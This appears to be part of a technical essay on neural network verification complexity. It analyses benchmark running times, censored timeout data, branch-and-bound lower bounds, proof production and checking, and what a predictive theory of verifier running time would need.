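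Running a very simple tool is a good way to check whether the problems are hard enough. SuperSimple, which uses CROWN-style bounds without splitting, solved 149 of the 150 problems in the competition's malware benchmark. Most of the more elaborate tools solved no more than that, so the benchmark can't separate them.

### Families in which one quantity varies

To measure growth, researchers need networks that differ in size and as little else as possible. James Ferlez's lattice benchmark comes close. Its random networks have two inputs and N linear functions, where N runs from 8 to 64 in steps of eight. Ladner and colleagues don't list the size of each network, but the running times jump after every fourth one, which fits four networks of each size in rising order. On that assumption, these are the average times in seconds for proofs:

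| N | True specifications | Act | CORA | PyRAT | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 11.1 |
| 16 | 3 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 11.2 |
| 24 | 2 | 40 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 11.5 |
| 32 | 2 | 126 | 16.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| 40 | 3 | 308 | 103 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| 48 | 2 | No proof | 177 | 8.5 | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| 56 | 3 | No proof | 2 of 3 proved | 15.4 | 21.7 | 14.9 |
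| 64 | 2 | No proof | 412 | 15.5 | 34.6 | 15.5 |

PyRAT is about 40 times as fast as NeuralSAT on the smallest networks, but the two are equally fast on the largest. NeuralSAT took about 11 seconds on even the easiest ACAS Xu proofs, so most of its time on small networks is fixed overhead.

From N = 16 to N = 40, Act's time grows almost exactly as N⁴. At that rate, N = 48 would take about 640 seconds, slightly more than the limit of roughly 600 seconds, and Act found no proof at that size.

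Even in this family, the number of parameters and the maximum number of linear regions grow together, as about 4N⁴ and N⁴/8 respectively. Most of the parameters are zeros, because the benchmark stores each lattice as an ordinary fully connected network. Act might be slow because it multiplies by all those zeros or because it has to examine more regions. Running it on the same functions without the stored zeros would help to tell these explanations apart.

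Networks built from random 3-SAT formulas are useful for comparing tools because the right answer is known. Edoardo Manino's benchmark contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas. A formula with v variables and c clauses gives a network with c + 2v hidden neurons, as in Sälzer and Lange's one-layer construction.

These problems are too small to show much about how solving time grows. Bright, which finished seventh in the competition, solved each of the 100 in under 1.5 seconds. The number of clauses per variable also varies, from one to five. Random formulas are hardest at about 4.3 clauses per variable, so a better series would keep that ratio while increasing the number of variables. A formula with 50 variables and 215 clauses would give 315 hidden neurons, and one with 200 variables and 860 clauses would give 1,260.

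### Proofs, violations and missing answers

A total of "solved" problems mixes two different abilities. These are some results for the 3-SAT networks:

| Tool | Proofs, out of 50 | Violations, out of 50 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |
| Act | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Comparisons should count proofs and violations separately. NNV solved half of the problems without proving any specification, so its score of 50% doesn't help an engineer who needs to certify a controller. Running times should also be reported separately. On the largest lattice networks, Vibecheck took about 35 seconds to prove a specification but only 2.5 seconds to find a violation, so an average over both mostly depends on how many specifications are false.

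A timeout shows only that the running time exceeds the limit. Statisticians call such data censored. In their CPU study, König and colleagues count each timeout as the time limit when they average running times, which makes slow tools look faster than they are.

Suppose a tool solves three problems in 10, 20 and 40 seconds and times out on two others:

| Method | Limit of 100 s | Limit of 1,000 s, same two timeouts |
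|---|---|---|
| Average of solved problems | 23 s | 23 s |
| Average with timeouts counted as the limit | 54 s | 414 s |
| Median of all five | 40 s | 40 s |

An average that leaves out timeouts ignores the hardest problems, and one that counts each timeout as the time limit depends on that limit. The median is reliable here because more than half of the runs finished. CORA's average times on the lattice networks are affected in the same way. At N = 56, its two successful proofs took 401 seconds on average, slightly less than the 412 seconds at N = 64. If the third run reached the limit of about 600 seconds, the true average for N = 56 is at least 467 seconds.

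SuperSimple returns "unknown" when its bounds are too loose, and more time would not change that. A tool that runs out of memory would need a larger machine or a method that uses less memory. The competition's table of running times marks all these cases with the same dash, so readers can't tell which runs were close to finishing.

### Memory and tightness

Memory often limits bound propagation in practice, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out, so a comparison should report peak memory as well as running time. CORA's time on the lattice networks rises sixfold between N = 32 and N = 40, a much steeper increase than at smaller N. Measuring memory could show whether the tool had to switch to smaller batches at that point.

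Verifying a transformer can take more memory than is available, even when the model is small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that a full polynomial zonotope for GPT-2 has 768², or about 590,000, terms for each attention score. A text of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) has about 25,000 such scores in one layer. At four bytes per term, storing them all would take about 59 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of any graphics processor at VNN-COMP 2026. The paper's method computes the bounds directly instead and takes about one second per text.

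A fast tool is also of little use if its bounds are too loose to prove anything, as CROWN's single success in GPT-2's second layer shows. A comparison can report tightness as the gap between the proved bound and the worst output that a search can find. In the earlier two-ReLU example, this gap is 2 with interval bounds and 1 with back-substitution. Plotting the gap against time would show whether a slower tool's extra time produces tighter bounds.

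### Fitting a growth curve

A simple model for running time is

t = a + b · Nᵖ,

where a is the fixed cost and p is the growth rate. Leaving out a can lead to bad predictions. Vibecheck's time on the lattice networks rises by a factor of only 1.7 from N = 8 to N = 32. Fitting t = b · Nᵖ to those four sizes predicts about four seconds for N = 64, but the actual time was 35 seconds.

The fit should include timeouts by using the probability that a run exceeds the time limit, as medical researchers do for patients still alive when a study ends. It also needs an error range, and two or three proofs per size are too few for a reliable one. Ferlez generated 240 networks, 30 of each size, and running them all with a 600-second limit would take at most 40 hours per tool. Researchers could then draw 30 networks at random from each size, allowing repeats, and refit the curve. After they do this a thousand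 times, the middle 95% of the values of p would give the range.

Average time and growth rate can favour different tools. The table gives an example, with invented proof times in seconds for four networks that differ only in size.

| Neurons | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 60 |
| 200 | 8 | 120 |
| 400 | 64 | 240 |
| 800 | 512 | 480 |
| Average | 146 | 225 |

Tool A has the better average, but its time grows as the cube of the number of neurons, while Tool B's grows linearly. With a limit of 300 seconds, both tools would solve the three smallest networks and time out on the largest. Tool A would look better on every problem either tool solved, although Tool B is already faster at 800 neurons.

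If the same growth continues, a network with 3,200 neurons takes Tool A about nine hours and Tool B 32 minutes. If the error range for Tool A's growth rate runs from 2.6 to 3.4, its predicted time is between 5 and 16 hours, and Tool B is the better choice even at the lower end. For a controller with 200 neurons that an engineer retrains every day, Tool A is the better choice because it needs eight seconds per proof, compared with Tool B's two minutes.

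## What a complexity theory of neural network verification would need

The closest precedent for such a theory is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logic formula. SAT is NP-complete, like the verification of ReLU networks, yet Buss (2018), in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, reports that practical solvers almost routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables. According to the University of Waterloo course page *Satisfiability Solving*, some formulas with fewer than 100 variables are too hard for every current algorithm. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Ganesh and Vardi (2020), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers*, ask what else could explain why the solvers work.

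### What theory explains about SAT

The limits of a proof system called resolution explain some of the failures. When a typical solver finds that no assignment works, the record of its run is essentially a resolution proof. Resolution's only rule derives "Y or Z" from "X or Y" and "not X or Z". The proof ends when it derives a clause with no literals, which no assignment satisfies. Buss cites Armin Haken's 1985 theorem that some formulas need resolution proofs of exponential length. Haken's formulas state that n + 1 pigeons can sit in n holes without sharing. A person can refute this by counting, but resolution has no rule for counting. A solver limited to resolution therefore takes exponential time on these formulas, however it chooses its next step.

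Backdoor size and treewidth explain some of the successes. A backdoor set is a group of variables that make the rest of the formula easy to solve once they have values. Given a backdoor set of k variables, a solver has to try at most 2ᵏ cases. Treewidth measures how closely the links between variables resemble a tree. In a long chain where each clause joins only neighbouring variables, a solver can work from one end to the other and store only a few combinations at a time, so its running time is exponential in the treewidth but not in the length of the chain.

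These measures do not explain most of what solvers achieve. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider distinguishes research on structure that guarantees a running time, such as small backdoor sets, from research on structure that correlates with running time, such as communities of variables that share many clauses. Edward Zulkoski, who tested many of these measures on a large scale for a doctoral thesis, suggests that solvers do well because they search locally, staying within one part of the formula for a while. In another thesis, Chanseok Oh found that solvers' proofs for real-world formulas consist mostly of short clauses. Users cannot predict from either finding how long a new formula will take.

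A short proof may also be hard to find. Atserias's *Proof Complexity and Its Relations to SAT-Solving* covers a theorem that searching for resolution proofs is NP-hard, even if the search is allowed more time when the shortest proof is longer. A short proof therefore does not guarantee that a solver will be fast, though a lower bound on proof length can still show that a solver must be slow.

In a neural network, the unstable neurons form a backdoor set, because once each is fixed as on or off, a linear program can solve the rest of the problem. Low treewidth is less helpful. Verification is NP-complete even for networks with one input and four neurons per layer, which have a treewidth of at most 7 because each layer connects only to its neighbours. The chain argument fails because a neuron passes on a real number, which can hold far more information than a two-valued logical variable.

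### A lower bound on branch and bound

Branch and bound is the analogue of resolution. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan et al., 2019) shows that many earlier verifiers are special cases of it. A finished search tree is a proof, because its final subproblems cover every case and each has a bound that rules out a violation. If every possible tree is large, every verifier that uses the same kind of bounds and splits must be slow. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that the number of subproblems often approximates the total time spent on bounds well.

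An example that Robert Jeroslow published in 1974 for integer programs can be adapted to ReLU networks. Take an odd number n of inputs between −1 and 1, and let

g = max(0, x₁) + … + max(0, xₙ) − max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ).

The specification is g ≤ (n − 1)/2. A short argument proves it. Let A be the number of positive inputs.

- The positive inputs add up to at most A, so g ≤ A.
- The last ReLU is at least x₁ + … + xₙ. Subtracting this sum from the first n ReLUs leaves only the sizes of the negative inputs, so g ≤ n − A.
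- A is a whole number and n is odd, so the smaller of A and n − A is at most (n − 1)/2.

A verifier can enclose each unstable ReLU in a triangle and split on neurons. The triangle lets max(0, xᵢ) be as large as (xᵢ + 1)/2, so if the inputs add up to 0, the first n ReLUs can total n/2, which is ½ above the limit.

Splitting improves the bound only slowly. A neuron that is on still reaches (xᵢ + 1)/2 at xᵢ = 1, and one that is off reaches it at xᵢ = −1. As long as fewer than half of the n neurons are on and fewer than half are off, the other inputs can bring the sum back to 0, so the bound stays at n/2. Each branch must therefore continue until (n + 1)/2 neurons are on or (n + 1)/2 are off, which produces at least C(n + 1, (n + 1)/2) final subproblems.

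| ReLUs in the network | Final subproblems, at least |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 252 |
| 20 | 184,756 |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |

No rule for choosing neurons can improve on these numbers. But a verifier that could split on the count A would need only two subproblems, A ≤ (n − 1)/2 and A ≥ (n + 1)/2. The lower bound applies to one kind of proof, and the specification itself is easy to verify.

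A theory therefore needs lower bounds for each kind of proof that verifiers build. Troxell and colleagues distinguish four: a single bound for the whole input region, a set of smaller regions with a bound for each, a proof that no activation pattern allows a violation, and an enclosure that the verifier propagates forward through the network. Some verifiers also reuse facts across branches, so their proofs are not trees. NeuralSAT, described in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), does this with learned clauses. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a rule that merges the bounds of two branches into a fact about their parent. The limits in the table do not apply to verifiers that reuse facts in these ways.

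### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers output their proofs, which lets researchers measure proof length. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added this ability to Marabou. Each proof consists of the search tree and a list of multipliers for each leaf subproblem. The checker multiplies the subproblem's equations by these numbers, adds the results and confirms that the sum contradicts the known bounds.

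The two-ReLU example with the limit y ≤ 4.5 has such a proof, with one split on h₂. When h₂ is off, the checker takes these facts:

- 2 × the upper line for h₁, which gives 2h₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 2
- 1 × the input limit x₁ ≤ 1
- 1 × the input limit x₂ ≤ 1

Together they give y ≤ 4. A similar list settles the case where h₂ is on. The checker does not have to search or solve a linear program.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers are needed to prove a contradiction among linear inequalities in d variables. If a subproblem fixes every ReLU, the network's inputs are the only variables, so a controller with five inputs needs at most six multipliers per subproblem. A long proof is therefore long mostly because it has many subproblems.

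In Isac and colleagues' tests on the ACAS Xu networks, producing proofs slowed Marabou by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof usually took much less time than finding it. Of the 1.46 million final subproblems, 77 failed the check, probably because of rounding errors. A separate solver with more reliable arithmetic then solved each of these in under 20 seconds.

The proofs can contain a lot of unnecessary material. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues traced which intermediate facts each conclusion used and deleted the rest. Across several benchmarks, their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. The length of a verifier's proof is therefore only an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification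 of Neural Networks* (2025) aims for shorter proofs by first verifying a simplified network.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) proposes a proof format that several verifiers can share. The format lists the activation pattern of each final subproblem but leaves out the multipliers, so the checker has to solve each subproblem again. The paper tests it on 400 true specifications for 16 networks with 64 to 3,920 neurons. With NeuralSAT as the verifier, 363 problems completed both verification and checking within 1,000 seconds, compared with 70 for Marabou and its own checker. Some of this difference may come from the verifiers rather than the checkers.

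| Verifier | Final subproblems, mean | Final subproblems, median | Unstable neurons in a subproblem, mean | Unstable neurons in a subproblem, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 | 36 | 601 | 545 |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 | 180 | 414 | 179 |

NeuralSAT's trees are smaller, but the checker has to do more work on each subproblem. In the extreme case, a "proof" with no splits would be valid for every true specification, and the checker would have to do the entire verification. Proof length is a fair measure of difficulty only if the proof format also limits the work of checking each step.

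### A measure of size that is cheap to compute

To predict running time, a theory needs a measure of problem size that is faster to compute than the proof. A researcher could test a candidate measure on a few hundred problems, limit its computation to 1% of the verification time, and check whether it ranks the problems by the number of subproblems each one needs.

The number of unstable neurons is quick enough to compute, since one run of CROWN finds it, but it was a weak predictor of timeouts. A closer match to a backdoor set is the smallest group of neurons that a verifier must split before its bounds settle every case. The two-ReLU example with the limit 4.5 has two unstable neurons, but splitting on h₂ alone is enough. But finding such a group can take more computation than the proof. If three of 300 neurons are enough, the proof needs at most eight final subproblems, while trying every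 group of three means computing about 36 million bounds.

Sampling takes less computation. In 1975, Donald Knuth described a way to estimate the size of a search tree without completing it. At each split, the program follows one half at random. If it reaches the end after k splits, it estimates that the tree has 2ᵏ final subproblems, and the average over many runs approaches the true number. In the smallest tree for the four-ReLU network above, half of the runs end after two splits and half after three, so the estimates are 4 and 8, and their average is 6, the correct number.

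The method works badly on lopsided trees. Suppose every split settles one half immediately and the tree ends after 30 splits, with 31 final subproblems. Most runs then give very small estimates, and about one in 500 million gives an estimate of a billion. A verifier could still use the method to warn an engineer that a balanced tree will be too large to finish.

### Upper and lower bounds that match

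The measure should also give both upper and lower bounds on running time. Froese and colleagues come closest, with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows as (ℓ − 1)d and a matching lower bound under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But their bounds depend only on the network's dimensions, so they are the same for easy and hard specifications.

The number of unstable neurons, k, depends on the specification. Trying every activation pattern of these neurons requires solving at most 2ᵏ linear programs. A lower bound follows from the reduction Soltanalian uses, which turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network with 4m ReLUs. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Francis Zane proved in 2001 that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of clauses if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Under that hypothesis, worst-case verification time must therefore also be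 exponential in k.

These bounds match only loosely, because the base of the exponential could be much smaller than 2. For k = 100, 2ᵏ is about 10³⁰, while 1.1ᵏ is about 14,000. A useful theory would have to determine the base, at least for the networks that engineers train.

### A model of trained networks

Worst-case bounds also cover networks that nobody would train. To predict typical verification times, theorists need a probability model that produces networks like trained ones and is simple enough for proofs. They could test it by drawing networks from the model, training others of the same shape, and running the same verifier on both sets. The distribution of subproblem counts should be the same for both, including the rare slow cases.

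Hanin and Rolnick's region counts for random weights are a start, but their model includes neither a specification nor a training method. Soltanalian's theorem about noisy weights is not enough either, because it starts from hand-built networks.

Random networks could be a misleading guide to how hard it is to verify trained controllers, just as random formulas are for industrial SAT problems. Random formulas are easy to define and theorists have studied them closely, but SAT solvers can handle industrial formulas with far more variables than the random ones they can solve.

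### Running time and accepted error

An engineer may not need the exact maximum of a network's output. If the network has few inputs, accepting a small error can keep the running time from growing exponentially with the number of neurons. In the two-ReLU example, y changes by at most 4 times the largest change in either input. Dividing the square of inputs into 40 × 40 cells puts every input within 0.025 of a cell's centre in each coordinate. Running the network at the 1,600 centres therefore gives the maximum to within 0.1.

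The same grid needs about 100 million runs for five inputs and 1.7 × 10¹⁹ for twelve. Each run takes longer on a deeper network, and the grid must be finer if the output changes faster, as it does in the ten-layer zigzag, which has slopes of about a million.

With many inputs, accepting an error does not help in the worst case. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum to within any constant factor is still NP-hard.

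*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, measured this tradeoff in proofs of accuracy for small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, running the model on all 16.8 million possible lists proves its exact accuracy. Shorter proofs use an explanation of how the model works to cover many lists at once, but they guarantee a lower accuracy.

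Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof on 151 trained models. Explanations that described a model more faithfully gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was small, irregular errors in the weights, which no explanation covered. A short proof has to assume the worst case for each error, and these worst cases add up.

*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross, applied the approach to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Both experiments used tiny models with finite lists of inputs. A theory of verification would have to predict the same kind of tradeoff between time and tightness for controllers with continuous inputs.

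### Combining network, plant and horizon

An engineer would like to calculate the time for a closed loop from separate facts about the controller, the plant and the number of steps. A simple rule of this kind uses the growth of error. Suppose each step multiplies the width of a box of states by a factor g. If the starting range has width w in each of d state variables and the final boxes may be at most W wide, a verifier must divide the starting set into about

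(gᵀ · w/W)ᵈ

parts for a horizon of T steps. The total time is this number multiplied by T and by the cost of one step. If the result is below 1, no division is needed.

For the loop that halves its state, a verifier that bounds the controller separately has g = 1.5. Keeping the final boxes as narrow as the starting range over 20 steps requires splitting that range into about 3,325 parts, or 1.2 × 10¹⁴ with four state variables and the same growth. A verifier that tracks how the control input depends on the state has g = 0.5 and needs only one part. Reducing g slightly can therefore save more time than computing each bound much faster.

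Researchers could test the rule by measuring g over five steps and using it to predict the number of parts after 50 steps. The rule would probably fail where g changes along the way, for example when the states reach a region where more neurons are unstable.

The complexity no longer depends on the horizon if a certificate replaces the step-by-step analysis. For linear plants with shallow or lattice controllers, the method in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* can check a simple kind of certificate, a set of states where every step that starts in the set also ends in it.

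### Rounded numbers

Most complexity results assume exact arithmetic, but controllers and verifiers both round. Exact calculation is possible, but if every weight has 24 binary digits after the point, each layer adds 24 digits to the result. A six-layer controller adds 144 digits per step, or 7,200 over 50 steps of the control loop, not counting digits added by the plant. The deployed controller never computes the exact result, because it rounds at every layer.

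A realistic theory would count the time for this arithmetic and prove properties of the rounded controller. One test is to run the controller on its actual hardware at inputs where the proof leaves almost no margin, and look for violations. Soltanalian counts individual bit operations and rounds the noisy weights, but still assumes that the network adds and multiplies exactly. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker with exact arithmetic, which guards against rounding in the verifier but not in the controller. The checker offers several modes because greater reliability usually makes checking slower.

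### Predictions that experiments could refute

A theory should make numerical predictions before anyone runs the verifier. For example, the lower bound above implies that a verifier using only triangles and neuron splits must produce at least 184,756 final subproblems for the 20-ReLU network. If a verifier finishes with fewer, either the proof of the bound is wrong or the verifier uses some other technique.

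Trained networks are a harder test. A theorist could publish a formula based on controllers with 50, 100 and 200 neurons, then use it to predict the median number of subproblems for controllers with 400 neurons. Kaulen and colleagues came closest to this by forecasting timeouts, but they trained and tested each forecast on the same network. They also write that nobody knows what makes some problems harder than others.

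### Structure, design or measurement

Researchers disagree less about these requirements than about where to start. One option is to look for structural parameters, as SAT theorists did with backdoor sets. A theorem about a parameter covers every network in which it is small, including networks not yet trained. Negative results also save effort. After the work of Froese and colleagues, nobody needs to look for an algorithm that keeps the number of inputs out of the exponent of its running time for every network. Vardi, in *Boolean Satisfiability*, lists clarifying concepts, finding inherent limits and explaining experiments among the purposes of theory. The main objection is that decades of similar work on SAT have not produced a parameter that reliably predicts a solver's running time.

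Another option is to restrict architectures or training so that verification is fast. Unlike SAT users, who usually can't change the problem behind a formula, an engineer can choose a different controller. With a small lattice network, the engineer can calculate a limit on the verification time before training starts. Certified training gives no such limit, but with it only about 5% of checks in Kaulen's benchmark went unfinished. The resulting network is less accurate or, with lattices, sometimes much larger. Even if the network is easy to verify, the closed loop may not be, because its difficulty also depends on the plant and the horizon.

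The last option is to measure running time empirically. Kaulen and colleagues point out that statistical models already predict running times for SAT and other NP-complete problems reasonably well, although the causes of the variation are poorly understood. An engineer with a fixed budget can use such a forecast today, and theorists can try to explain surprising measurements. But a new verifier can make the forecast outdated.
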